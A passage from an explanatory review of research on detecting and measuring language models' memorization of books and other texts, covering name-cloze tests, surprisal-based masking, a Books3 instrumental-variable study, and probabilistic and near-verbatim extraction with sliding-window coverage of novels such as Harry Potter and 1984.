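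They tried the method on only four novels: *Pride and Prejudice*, Ann Radcliffe's *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, Chaim Potok's *The Chosen* and *The Silmarillion*. The scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the name scores, but with so few books this is weak evidence that the two are related. By the standard test, four unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 23% of the time. The more interesting result is that *The Silmarillion* scored lower than its name score would predict, as one would expect if ChatGPT had been guessing characters from Tolkien's world.

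As a control, the researchers used an unpublished draft that a young novelist gave them of her next book. ChatGPT scored 0.005 on 100 excerpts from the draft, compared with 0.038 on the lowest-scoring of the four novels. That is about 5 matching tokens per 1,000, compared with 38. But the tokens in a passage are not independent, and four perfectly continued passages would be enough to produce 40 matches. The draft was also in Chinese, and the researchers translated it into English with DeepL. They acknowledge that machine-translated prose may be harder or easier to predict than a novelist's English. Part of the difference may therefore have nothing to do with memory.

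A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms but could miss many texts the model has read. Janicki and colleagues asked six models to continue their scientific extracts and required a match of at least 20 tokens out of about 37. No model passed on any of the new papers. Only Llama 3.1 70B passed on any of the old papers, and it did so on 1% of them.

### Hiding the words that are hardest to predict

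In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use a fill-in-the-blank test that hides the words hardest to predict from the rest of the passage, instead of relying on names. In their example, two people sit perfectly still "with our radar humming" after a knock at the door. A reader filling in "radar" would probably try many other words first.

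To find such words, the researchers use BERT as a reference model. They measure a word's surprisal, which is high when BERT gives the word a low probability in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log P(w \mid \text{context})$$

They also try choosing words by rank, meaning the number of other words to which BERT gives a higher probability. Rank and probability can lead to different choices. If BERT gives "door" 95% and "gate" 4%, "gate" has a low probability but is still the second most likely word, so a model could easily guess it without having read the book.

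As an optional step, the researchers then discard any chosen word that a small chatbot can guess. They hide the remaining words one at a time and ask the model under test to fill in each one. They count a passage as memorized only if the model gets at least two words right, which guards against a single lucky guess. Like the name test, the method needs only the model's answers.

They tested the method on 8,000 passages, about half from popular older books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. In the table, precision is the share of flagged passages that came from the older books, and recall is the share of passages from the older books that the test flagged. Flagging passages at random would give a precision of about 50%.

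| Test | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall | GPT-3.5 precision | GPT-3.5 recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Continue the passage | 56.8% | 63.6% | 53.3% | 69.7% |
| Restore character names | 82.2% | 75.3% | 83.1% | 47.2% |
| Restore low-probability words | 81.9% | 61.8% | 75.8% | 11.7% |
| Restore words with many likelier alternatives | 82.6% | 63.9% | 73.5% | 10.5% |

For GPT-4, testing with surprising words was about as precise as testing with character names but found fewer of the older passages. For GPT-3.5, names were clearly better on both counts. The comparison may favour names, because the older passages come from popular books featured in Chang and colleagues' study, which used a name test. The new method's main advantage is that it works on a page of description or a news article with no characters.

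Testing a model on words that BERT finds surprising also makes the main-character shortcut less useful, since recognizing a novel does not reveal that the missing word is "radar". Some of these words are still characters' names or invented places, though, and a model could guess those from the book's setting. BERT's training data also included *Fifty Shades of Grey*, so it may find that book's wording less surprising than it should. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and chose a small reference model because small models memorize less.

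A precision of 82.6% would be too low to settle a dispute about a single passage. Together, the precision and recall imply that the test flagged about 13% of the passages from the 2023 books, which GPT-4 should never have processed. If one passage in ten had been in the training data, instead of one in two, 35% of the flags would be correct. The older and newer books may also differ in style or subject, which could make the test look better or worse than it is.

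Methods that use a model's probabilities directly produced far fewer false positives when Ravichander and colleagues tested them on Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model. One method, which uses only the 5% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, reached a precision of 99.5%, compared with 75.8% for restoring character names. But it flagged only 10% of the older passages, while the name test flagged 29.6%. The researchers recommend using probabilities wherever they are available.

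## Does a high name score show that the full book was in the training data?

A model that supplies the missing names in a book may have learned them from the full text, or from quotations, reviews and study guides. To find out how much the full text adds, a researcher could train a large model twice, with and without a set of books, and compare the scores. That would cost far too much with a commercial model, so Jia and Nagaraj used Books3 as a natural experiment. Books3 contains whatever one pirate site happened to hold, so something close to chance had already decided which books were available for training.

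### A comparison of 12,916 books

For their February 2025 paper, they started with 794,081 books in an online catalogue and looked up how many reviews each had on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. They needed full texts to make the test passages, and got them from LibGen, another pirate library. This left 12,916 usable books, of which 6,349 are in Books3. They then tested six models on up to 100 passages from each book.

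Jia and Nagaraj used Chang and colleagues' code to produce the passages, but hid the names of places, buildings, vehicles and organizations as well as people. About 71% of the books with a recorded genre are non-fiction, and in a history of the First World War the missing name may be a country that any model could guess. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 12% on this test, compared with 2.5% on the novels of the 2023 study. A book score of 12% is therefore ordinary on this test but would have stood out in the 2023 study.

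Directly comparing a model's scores on books in Books3 with its scores on other books would be misleading. If people who upload books to pirate sites prefer popular ones, the books in Books3 will have more reviews and quotations online, and a model could score higher on them even if its developer never used the collection.

Jia and Nagaraj dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics. They needed something that affects whether a book is in Books3 but has no other connection with a model's score, so that any difference in scores that follows it must come from Books3. They chose the year of publication. The number of books in the collection rises sharply for years from about 2007, peaks between 2011 and 2014 and drops after 2018. Once popularity and quality are taken into account, they see no other reason why a model should do better on a book from 2018 than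 on one from 2022. Their variable is each year's share of the collection:

$$\text{Share}_t = \frac{\text{books in Books3 first published in year } t}{\text{all books in Books3}}$$

The calculation first estimates how strongly a year's share of the collection predicts whether a book from that year is in Books3. The probability rose by 7.7 points for each extra percentage point of share, so a book from a year with 7% of the collection, such as 2013, is about 46 points more likely to be in Books3 than a book from a year with 1%. The calculation then compares scores. If books from the 7% year score 1.3 points higher on average, and 46 more of every 100 are in Books3, then being in Books3 must add 1.3 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.8 points, to a book's score.

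That is the effect they found for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The intervals in the table follow from the standard errors they report.

| Model | Average score | Effect of Books3, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 1.5 to 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
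| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.4 |

Jia and Nagaraj also express these effects as percentages of each model's average, which makes them sound larger. The effects are then 23% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for GPT-4o, and between 7% and 9% for Llama 70B, Claude and Gemini. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag objects to their calling the result a gain in "performance". A model that restores three more names per hundred passages is not necessarily better at translating or summarizing. Sag accepts the name test as a sharp way to detect whether a model learned from a specific source.

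The effect was larger for books with few Goodreads reviews. Jia and Nagaraj suggest that the full text adds less for a popular book because a model can also learn about it from summaries and reviews, which are scarce for an obscure book. But for books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect was negative, which would mean that training on a book made a model worse at restoring its names. They call this result puzzling.

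### Other ways publication year could matter

The calculation depends on the assumption that publication year affects scores only through Books3. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, so the model would do poorly on a book from 2022 whatever Books3 contained. Jia and Nagaraj's own example, which compares 2018 with 2022, has this problem. They checked that their results held up after adjusting for each book's average rating and its number of reviews and ratings, but none of these adjustments removes books published after the cutoff. The cutoff cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-4o has more recent training data and shows nearly as large an effect. Repeating the analysis without the newest books would show how much the cutoff matters.

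Another of their checks gives a stronger reason for doubt. They compared scores for books from 2011 to 2020, the years best represented in Books3, with scores for all other books, whether or not each book was in the collection. If Books3 alone caused the gap between these groups, the gap would have to be smaller than the effect of being in Books3, because the collection lacks some books from those years and includes some from other years. The gap is larger than the estimated effect for all six models. It is 3.1 points for Llama 70B, compared with an estimated effect of 1.3, and 3.3 points for Gemini, compared with 1.1. Even Llama 8B has a gap of 1.1 points, with an estimated effect close to zero. Unless Books3 helped with books from some years far more than others, something else must be raising the scores for that decade.

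Age may also explain the puzzling result for popular books. The sample includes old books, and each year of the nineteenth century accounts for a tiny share of Books3. But the famous books from those years appear widely on the web, and models score very well on them. In the calculation, those high scores would count as evidence that popular books do better when they are *not* in Books3.

Other pirate libraries complicate the comparison further. All the test passages came from LibGen, so even the books missing from Books3 were in another pirate library by the time of the study. *MajinBook* (2025), a catalogue built from LibGen and Z-Library, describes their collections as partly overlapping. If a developer trained a model on LibGen, the model may have processed the "excluded" books too, and the study would underestimate the value of having the full text. If the developer used some other collection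 with a similar mix of publication years, the study would wrongly attribute that collection's effect to Books3.

The two Llama models are known to have been trained on Books3, so they can be used to check the method. It finds no effect for Llama 8B, and the effect for Llama 70B is less than half of that for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jia and Nagaraj write that their results suggest other leading developers also relied on Books3. That may be true, but the method is a poor guide to which developers used Books3, because it failed to detect the collection in Llama 8B.

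### How little an average reveals about one book

Suppose that the estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is exactly right, and an author wants to know whether the model was trained on a particular book. Jia and Nagaraj do not address this question, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Being in Books3 raises a book's score by 2.8 points, while scores vary from book to book with a standard deviation of 11 points. If the scores of both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that spread, the probability that a random included book scores higher than a random excluded one is:

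$$\Phi\left(\frac{2.8}{11\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.57$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Tossing a coin would give 50%. A strict threshold does not help much either, because one that wrongly flagged 1% of the excluded books would correctly flag only about 2% of the included ones. These numbers are approximate because the real scores are lopsided, with a median of 9% and a few books close to 100%.

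Testing more passages per book would barely help. With 100 passages and an average score of 12%, luck in the choice of passages produces a standard deviation of only about 3 points. Most of the 11 points must come from real differences between books, such as how famous they are and how easy their names are to guess.

A controlled experiment with different texts shows the same contrast between one document and many. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small version of the Allen Institute's open model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own copy, which was trained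 on the same data in the same order but without the additions.

The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the documents instead of using a name test. An added document that the model had processed once ranked above an excluded one 77% of the time. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of excluded documents, they detected only 3.8% of the added ones. The test also required an identical model trained without the text, which nobody has outside an experiment like this. Methods that used no second model stayed within seven points of the 50% expected by chance. With 13 matched pairs, however, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had been trained on the collection.

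Banaei and colleagues also found that training on related material can raise a document's probability. Scientific papers that they did not add to the training data became more probable by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a unit for differences in log probability). The increase was only 0.023 nats larger for papers they added. A rise in probability is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular text, unless the researcher can compare it with similar texts that the model was not trained on.

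### Four novels at 14 stages of training

Zhang and colleagues looked for the influence of excerpts by testing one model at different points in its training. They used OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, which has published the model's training data and more than 500 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They ran the name test at 14 of these checkpoints, using the same four novels as in their ten-token test. *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Mysteries of Udolpho* are in the public domain, while *The Chosen* and *The Silmarillion* are still in copyright.

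The scores for the public-domain novels jumped late in training, between steps 450,000 and 557,000 (each step adjusts the parameters based on about 4 million tokens). The scores for the copyrighted novels rose gradually. By step 50,000, OLMo could already supply one of the missing names in *The Silmarillion*, and it could supply a few more as training continued. This gradual rise would be expected if short excerpts from web pages appeared throughout the training data.

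Zhang and colleagues suggest that the late jump happened because OLMo reached the full public-domain novels only near the end of training, since books come last in the description of its training data. But Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) report in *OLMo* that they cut the data into pieces of 2,048 tokens and shuffled them. This makes the explanation very unlikely, because shuffling would have scattered the pages of *Pride and Prejudice* across the whole run.

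The timing of the jump suggests that repeated data may also have contributed to it. OLMo finished its first pass through the 2 trillion tokens at about step 477,000, within the period of the jump, and then started a second pass in a new order, so some pages of the novels would have come up again. But by step 557,000 the second pass had covered only about a sixth of the data, and Groeneveld and colleagues expected so little repetition to have a negligible effect. The adjustments to the parameters also became smaller as training went on, which may have helped the model keep what it had learned. Either change could have helped more with novels present in full than with those present only in scraps.

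The jump may also be small. OLMo got less than 1% of the names right on the classics as a group, so a few more correct answers on one novel would look like a large increase on a graph. With only two novels of each kind, chance could easily explain some of the difference.

OLMo's training data may also have included full copies of the copyrighted novels, not just excerpts. Its only dedicated book source was Project Gutenberg, which contributed about 56,000 public-domain works, but most of the data came from web pages, and people post pirated novels on the web. Zhang and colleagues do not report searching the data for the full texts.

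They conclude that a high name score cannot prove that a developer used the full text unless the developer has published the training data. This is logically sound, but OLMo's scores were low, so the experiment shows at most that excerpts can produce a few correct names, not a score like GPT-4's 76% on the first *Harry Potter* novel. The passages in that test came from all over the book, so a few famous quotations could not supply most of the names. The model would need text from much of the novel, many correct guesses, or both. The web could provide that much text for *Harry Potter*, but probably not for a novel that few people discuss or quote.

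### Looking for the sentences on the web

One way to investigate a correct answer is to check whether the sentence is available online. Spennemann (2023), in *What has ChatGPT read?*, did this with three archaeology books. He took ten sentences from each, five from pages that anyone can read in the Google Books preview and five from other pages. He hid a name in each sentence and collected eight answers from ChatGPT for each one. It was right 60% of the time on Patrick Kirch and Roger Green's *Hawaiki, Ancestral Polynesia*, 27.5% on Bruce Pascoe's *Dark Emu* and 22.5% on Alison Wylie's *Thinking from Things*. For the last two books, it did not do noticeably better on the preview pages.

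ChatGPT answered eleven of the 30 sentences consistently enough for Spennemann to search for their exact wording. Google found ten of them, but not the eleventh, which came from *Hawaiki*. Three of the ten appeared only in Google Books, whose search covers pages that readers cannot open. The other seven were also on other sites, including Scribd and DocPlayer, where users upload documents.

These searches show that ChatGPT could have learned most of the sentences from the web, but not that it learned only excerpts, because a file on DocPlayer may contain a whole book. Spennemann did not report searching for the sentences that ChatGPT got wrong. If those are just as easy to find online, the web copies do not explain why it got the others right.

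Spennemann's follow-up questions suggest that ChatGPT did not need to remember some of the sentences. In *Dark Emu*, people shoot at beer cans with "police-issue ____ pistols", and "Glock" is an obvious guess. A sentence in *Hawaiki* lists three anthropologists, Boas, Kroeber and Sapir. ChatGPT could fill in Boas or Kroeber, but when Spennemann hid Sapir, it offered Lowie, Malinowski and Mead. In another sentence, it could complete "Flannery and ____" with "Marcus", but could not fill in "Flannery" when that name was missing. A model that had memorized these last two sentences should have been able to fill in any of the names. Chang and colleagues' rule against a second name in the passage would have excluded both sentences.

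Spennemann suspects that much of ChatGPT's knowledge of archaeology comes from Wikipedia, which cites every genuine reference ChatGPT gave him. But Wikipedia tends to cite the same well-known works as other sources, and ChatGPT could have been trained on a book without retaining its sentences.

A publisher can make a cleaner comparison, because it knows which parts of its books it has given away. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) compares free previews with paywalled text from 34 technical books published by O'Reilly Media. The researchers had models pick out the original paragraph from a set of paraphrases instead of guessing hidden names. On paywalled paragraphs alone, GPT-4o scored higher on a book published before its training data ended than on a later one 82% of the time. Each estimate used fewer than 30 books, but the figure stayed between 79% and 87% when the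 researchers left out any one book.

The free previews cannot explain that result. Differences between older and newer books might explain part of it, since the paraphrases of one group could be easier to spot. If GPT-4o did recognize the paywalled text, OpenAI could still have obtained it from a pirate library or from a copy someone had posted on the open web.

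## How is the probability of a passage measured across a whole book?

A model can fill in a missing name correctly without having retained the author's sentences, so researchers test for retention by giving the model part of a passage and examining how it would continue.

The older version of this test gives a yes-or-no result. Researchers take a 100-token passage from the training data and give the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix. The model then generates 50 more, with the software picking the most probable token at each step. If these exactly match the passage's last 50 tokens, the suffix, the researchers count the passage as extracted. Google and Meta have published results from such tests in their reports on new models.

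### What a yes-or-no answer hides

A test that always picks the most probable token can fail because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage for which Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 positions in the suffix. It ranked the correct 37th token second, so the software picked a different one and the text diverged from the original. With the correct token there, the model would have completed the passage, because it ranked every remaining token first. The test records a failure, but if the software had drawn tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it would have produced the exact suffix 16.2% of the time.

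Another of their examples is the Wikipedia article on Yoshihiro Nikawadori, a Japanese handball player who competed at the 1988 Olympics. Pythia's most likely continuation matches the article except that it gives the year as 1984, so the passage again counts as a failure, even though the exact text has a probability of 9.09%.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. Pythia 2.8B passed the yes-or-no test on 1.3% of them, but had some chance of producing 9.04% word for word. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The higher figures are upper limits, because they include emails that would take an enormous number of attempts to produce.

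The yes-or-no test can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B passed it more often than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that was also trained on the Pile. But when the researchers allowed repeated attempts, they could extract more of the emails from GPT-Neo.

### Multiplying the token probabilities

Hayes and colleagues replaced the yes or no with a passage probability, the chance that the model produces the exact suffix when given the prefix. If the prefix has *a* tokens and the suffix has *j*, the formula is:

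$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

The probability of a suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix and all the suffix tokens before it. For example, a suffix of only three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80% would have a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. For a passage of 50 tokens, this requires a geometric mean of at least 87.1% per token, because 50 probabilities of 87.1% multiplied together give 0.1%. If 47 of the tokens were certain, the other three could have a probability of 10% each, but a fourth token at 10% would push the passage below the threshold.

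### Why the model does not have to write anything

A language model computes next-token probabilities at every position in its input, so researchers can feed it all 100 tokens of the real passage at once. They look up the probability of the actual 51st token at position 50, the probability of the 52nd at position 51, and so on to the end. The software adds the logarithms of these probabilities because multiplying many small numbers can cause rounding errors. Every prediction uses the real text before it, so the model cannot drift away from the book as it did in the Pythia example.

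Cooper and colleagues found that calculating a suffix's probability was faster than running the yes-or-no test, in which the model generates the suffix one token at a time. To compare the calculated probabilities with actual output, Hayes and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The exact suffixes appeared about as often as the formula predicted.

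Cooper and colleagues repeated the Enron experiment on the smaller Pythia models and got the same figures. They also noticed that the original team had left out the special token that marks the start of a text. Adding it changed the results only slightly, raising the upper limit for Pythia 1B from 5.27% to 5.52%.

### What top-k sampling changes

A model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including thousands that make no sense in context. Both teams therefore use top-k sampling with *k* = 40. At each step, they keep the 40 most likely tokens, set the probability of every other token to zero, and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

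A passage then scores zero if any of its 50 suffix tokens falls outside the top 40. This happened to about 9,000 of the 10,000 Enron emails with Pythia 2.8B, which explains the upper limit of 9.04%.

For passages that stay within the top 40, the scaling raises the score. If the discarded tokens had held 0.5% of the probability at every step, a 50-token passage would become about 28% more likely. Results for different values of *k* are therefore not directly comparable. With *k* = 1, the method keeps only the most likely token, so every passage scores either 0% or 100%, which makes it the same as the yes-or-no test.

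### How many attempts a probability implies

A passage probability can also be expressed as a number of attempts. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p<sub>z</sub>*, and the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p<sub>z</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To see the exact suffix at least once with probability *q*, a user needs:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

The last column of the table uses *q* = 95%.

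| Passage probability | Average per token | Average wait, in attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 98.6% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 95.5% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 91.2% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 87.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

Small differences per token add up quickly. Raising the average from 87.1% to 91.2% makes the whole passage ten times as likely.

These numbers matter more for someone trying to extract text from a model than for someone measuring what it retained. As Cooper and colleagues point out, a user without a copy of the book could not tell which of 1,000 continuations was the real one. However, software that searches for the most probable continuation, instead of drawing tokens at random, can sometimes find a low-probability passage on the first try.

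### Moving a window through the book

Fifty tokens are only a sentence or two, so Cooper and colleagues measure a whole book by repeating the calculation with a sliding window. They start at the first character of the book's text file in Books3 and take 100 tokens, usually 300 to 400 characters. They compute the passage probability using the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the other 50 as the suffix, then move 10 characters forward and do it again. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which makes about 27,000 windows.

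The windows overlap heavily because outsiders seldom know where developers cut a book into pieces for training, and because a passage may score much higher if the window starts a few words earlier or later. With a step of 10 characters, most characters in the book lie in roughly 15 to 20 different suffixes, which gives the test many chances to detect a memorized sentence. The researchers also tried steps of 1, 50 and 100 characters. They chose 10 because it missed little that a step of 1 would find and needed a tenth of the computation. Even so, their experiments on 200 books and 14 models took 394 GPU days, equivalent to running one AI chip for 13 months.

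The results can be drawn as a strip running from the start of the book on the left to the end on the right. Each character is coloured by the highest probability among all the suffixes that contain it, and dark areas show where the model has retained the text.

The strip covers the whole file, which may include more than the book. The Books3 copy of *1984* has an editor's foreword and an appendix that Llama 3.1 70B did not memorize, and the file for the first *Harry Potter* novel ends with the opening chapter of the second. Such additions can slightly raise or lower a book's score.

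### From windows to coverage

Coverage turns the windows into one figure for the book. It is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold τ:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\,\Bigl|\bigcup_{z:\,p_z \ge \tau} \text{span}(z)\Bigr|$$

Here *L* is the length of the book in characters, and span(*z*) is the set of characters in the suffix of window *z*. The union sign means that a character counts only once, however many successful suffixes contain it.

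Earlier studies usually reported an average extraction rate, which is the number of successful passages divided by the number tested. A toy book of 1,000 characters shows the difference. Suppose that every prefix and every suffix is 200 characters long and that the window moves 100 characters at a time, which gives seven windows:

| Window | Characters in the suffix | Passage probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
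| 1 | 201–400 | 0% |
| 2 | 301–500 | 12% |
| 3 | 401–600 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 501–700 | 0% |
| 5 | 601–800 | 3% |
| 6 | 701–900 | 0.02% |
| 7 | 801–1,000 | 0% |

At a threshold of 1%, windows 2 and 5 succeed, so the extraction rate is 2 out of 7, or 29%. Their suffixes together cover 400 characters, so the coverage is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% adds window 3 and raises the extraction rate to 43%. Coverage rises only to 50%, because window 2's suffix already covered half of the new one.

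In a real book the two figures can be much further apart, because the windows overlap more. Suppose that 1% of a novel's windows succeed. Coverage will be 15% to 20% if their suffixes never overlap, but only slightly above 1% if the windows form one unbroken run. Coverage is a generous measure because it counts a character as retained if even one of the 15 to 20 suffixes that include it succeeds.

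High coverage also does not mean that the model would write out the book on request. Every window starts with 50 tokens of the real text, so anyone trying to rebuild a novel this way would already need about half of it for the prefixes.

The bigger problem with average rates is that researchers usually calculate them over a whole collection, which hides differences between books. Cooper and colleagues drew three samples of 40,000 random passages from 4,000 books in Books3. Llama 3.1 70B reached the 0.1% threshold on only about 0.6% of the passages, although it has memorized nearly all of *1984*. A model that had memorized all of one book in 200 and nothing of the others would average 0.5%.

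### Counting passages that are almost identical

All the measurements so far require an exact match, which a single space can prevent. For example, *The Great Gatsby* contains "money—that", but a model may be more likely to generate "money— that". The exact passage can then score close to zero even though the model reproduces every word. Editions of a novel often differ in such details, so the test may not use the edition that the model retained best.

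Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, extend the method to near-verbatim text. They allow up to five edits in a 50-token suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The near-verbatim probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the suffixes within that limit:

$$p_{z,5} = \sum_{v:\,\text{dist}(v,\,\text{suffix}) \le 5} \Pr(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

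In one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gives the exact suffix a probability of 14.3%. Two slightly different versions have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the model will produce one of the three at least 35.8% of the time. The yes-or-no test fails here too, because one of the altered versions is more likely than the exact suffix.

Adding up the probabilities of every variant is impossible in practice because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace at most two tokens in a 50-token suffix. (Hayes and colleagues give 39.2 million for exactly two replacements, apparently because they forgot to square the vocabulary size.) Having the model write many continuations and counting the close ones gives an estimate instead, but for a passage with a near-verbatim probability of 0.1%, a reliable estimate would take about 100,000 continuations.

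### A lower limit from 20 candidates

The researchers instead use a version of beam search, a standard method for finding probable continuations. It starts with the prefix and keeps a list of the 20 most probable beginnings of a continuation. At each step, it extends each beginning with the 40 most likely next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the last token, it starts from all 800 candidates, discards those more than five edits from the book's text, and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

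The sum can never be higher than the true near-verbatim probability, because it adds the exact probabilities of only some of the close variants. It is usually not far below, because a search that stays close to the model's top choices will find most suffixes with a probability of at least 0.1%. Such a suffix can depart from the model's first choice no more than nine times in 50 tokens, since any other choice has a probability of at most 50%. In the Llama 1 example, the search found enough variants to raise the total from 14.3% to 71.6%. For another passage, the sum was 89.4% of an estimate based on 10,000 generated continuations, and it took about as much computation as generating 20.

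The beam search misses some passages, including exact matches. On 10,000 Wikipedia articles from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the basic beam search found 142 exact passages, while the single-pass method found 161. A refined version recovers much of what the basic version misses by discarding candidates as soon as they can no longer end up within five edits of the original passage, which leaves room for better ones.

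### How much the close variants add

For *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues tested the three sizes of Llama 2 with the refined search. They moved the window 20 characters at a time instead of 10 and removed material specific to the edition, which left 13,390 windows. Using the 0.1% threshold and allowing five edits, they extracted 240 passages from the 7B model, 535 from the 13B model and 4,324 from the 70B model.

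Counting close variants as well as exact matches raised the number of passages found from 164 to 240 for the smallest model, an increase of 46%, and from 2,718 to 4,324 for the largest, an increase of 59%. For the 70B model, the share of successful windows rose from about 20% to 32%. Coverage may rise by less, because the new passages may overlap with those that exact matching already found.

For the 70B model, 1,289 of the 1,606 additional passages had an exact probability of zero, so most were not borderline cases. Yet the average near-verbatim probability of the 1,606 was 8.6%, and the highest was 86.3%. The near-verbatim versions differed from the book mainly in spelling, punctuation and minor grammar. The researchers suggest this may be because the model was trained on several editions. If so, counting near-verbatim matches could add fewer passages for a recent novel with only one edition.

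The gain is similar for Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of the 10,000 articles whose opening passage could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B. The second row uses the basic beam search.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing five edits improved the yes-or-no test more than switching to exact probabilities did. A researcher who can see a model's output but not its probabilities could therefore recover much of the difference by accepting close matches.

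A looser standard could also wrongly count text as memorized. The researchers checked this with 5,000 Wikipedia pages created after OLMo 2's training data ended. Across the three sizes of the model, only five pages produced a match, and all five contained wording that had appeared in older pages online, such as a stock description of how Philippine provinces elect their boards.

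## Which books do open-weight models hold, and how much of each?

Cooper and colleagues ran their sliding window over 200 books from Books3 with each of 14 open-weight models. Most of the models could reproduce almost nothing from most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024 and which had memorized several books almost entirely.

The researchers first posted the study in 2025, and figures from older versions still circulate. The first version included 36 books, and a later one included 50 books and 17 models. For the current version, revised in 2026, the researchers tested 200 books but left out three of the smaller models. They also ran Llama 3.1 in the number format Meta had trained it to use, which changed its results slightly but none of the conclusions. The 2026 version reports coverage for all 200 books, and its figures replace the earlier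 ones.

### How the researchers chose the 200 books

The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100 themselves. They started with *The Great Gatsby* and books by the authors suing Meta, then added popular novels, some public-domain classics and a few academic titles they liked. When they saw that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized certain very popular books, they added more bestsellers. The chosen half is therefore bound to contain a larger share of heavily memorized books than Books3 as a whole.

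The revised results for Llama 3.1 70B clearly show the difference between the two halves. These counts use the study's lowest threshold, a passage probability of 0.1%.

| Coverage | Random books | Chosen books |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 2% | 89 | 37 |
| 2% to 10% | 9 | 24 |
| 10% to 50% | 2 | 24 |
| Over 50% | 0 | 15 |

Only the random half can support an estimate for the whole collection, and 100 books is a small sample. Two of the 100 had coverage above 10%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7%, or about 500 to 14,000 of the collection's 196,640 books. None of the random books had coverage above 50%, but as many as 7,000 books in the collection could. Cooper and colleagues warn that they tested only about 0.1% of Books3, too little for general claims about the rest.

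The sample is much better suited to showing how much books can differ, partly because the researchers deliberately looked for extremes.

### A low average and a few very high scores

Of the 13 models in that experiment, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest success rate on random Books3 passages, at only about 0.6%.

The 100 random books have an average coverage of 1.7%. Two of them, Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, account for nearly half of that average. Half of the random books have coverage of 0.55% or less.

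Llama 3.1 70B has 96.3% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 81.2% coverage of *1984*. The *1984* figure would be higher if the Books3 file did not include the foreword and appendix.

The next table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on both books. Each column gives coverage at a different threshold.

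| Model and book | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 96.27% | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.43% | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 34.83% | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.32% | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.41% | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.36% | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

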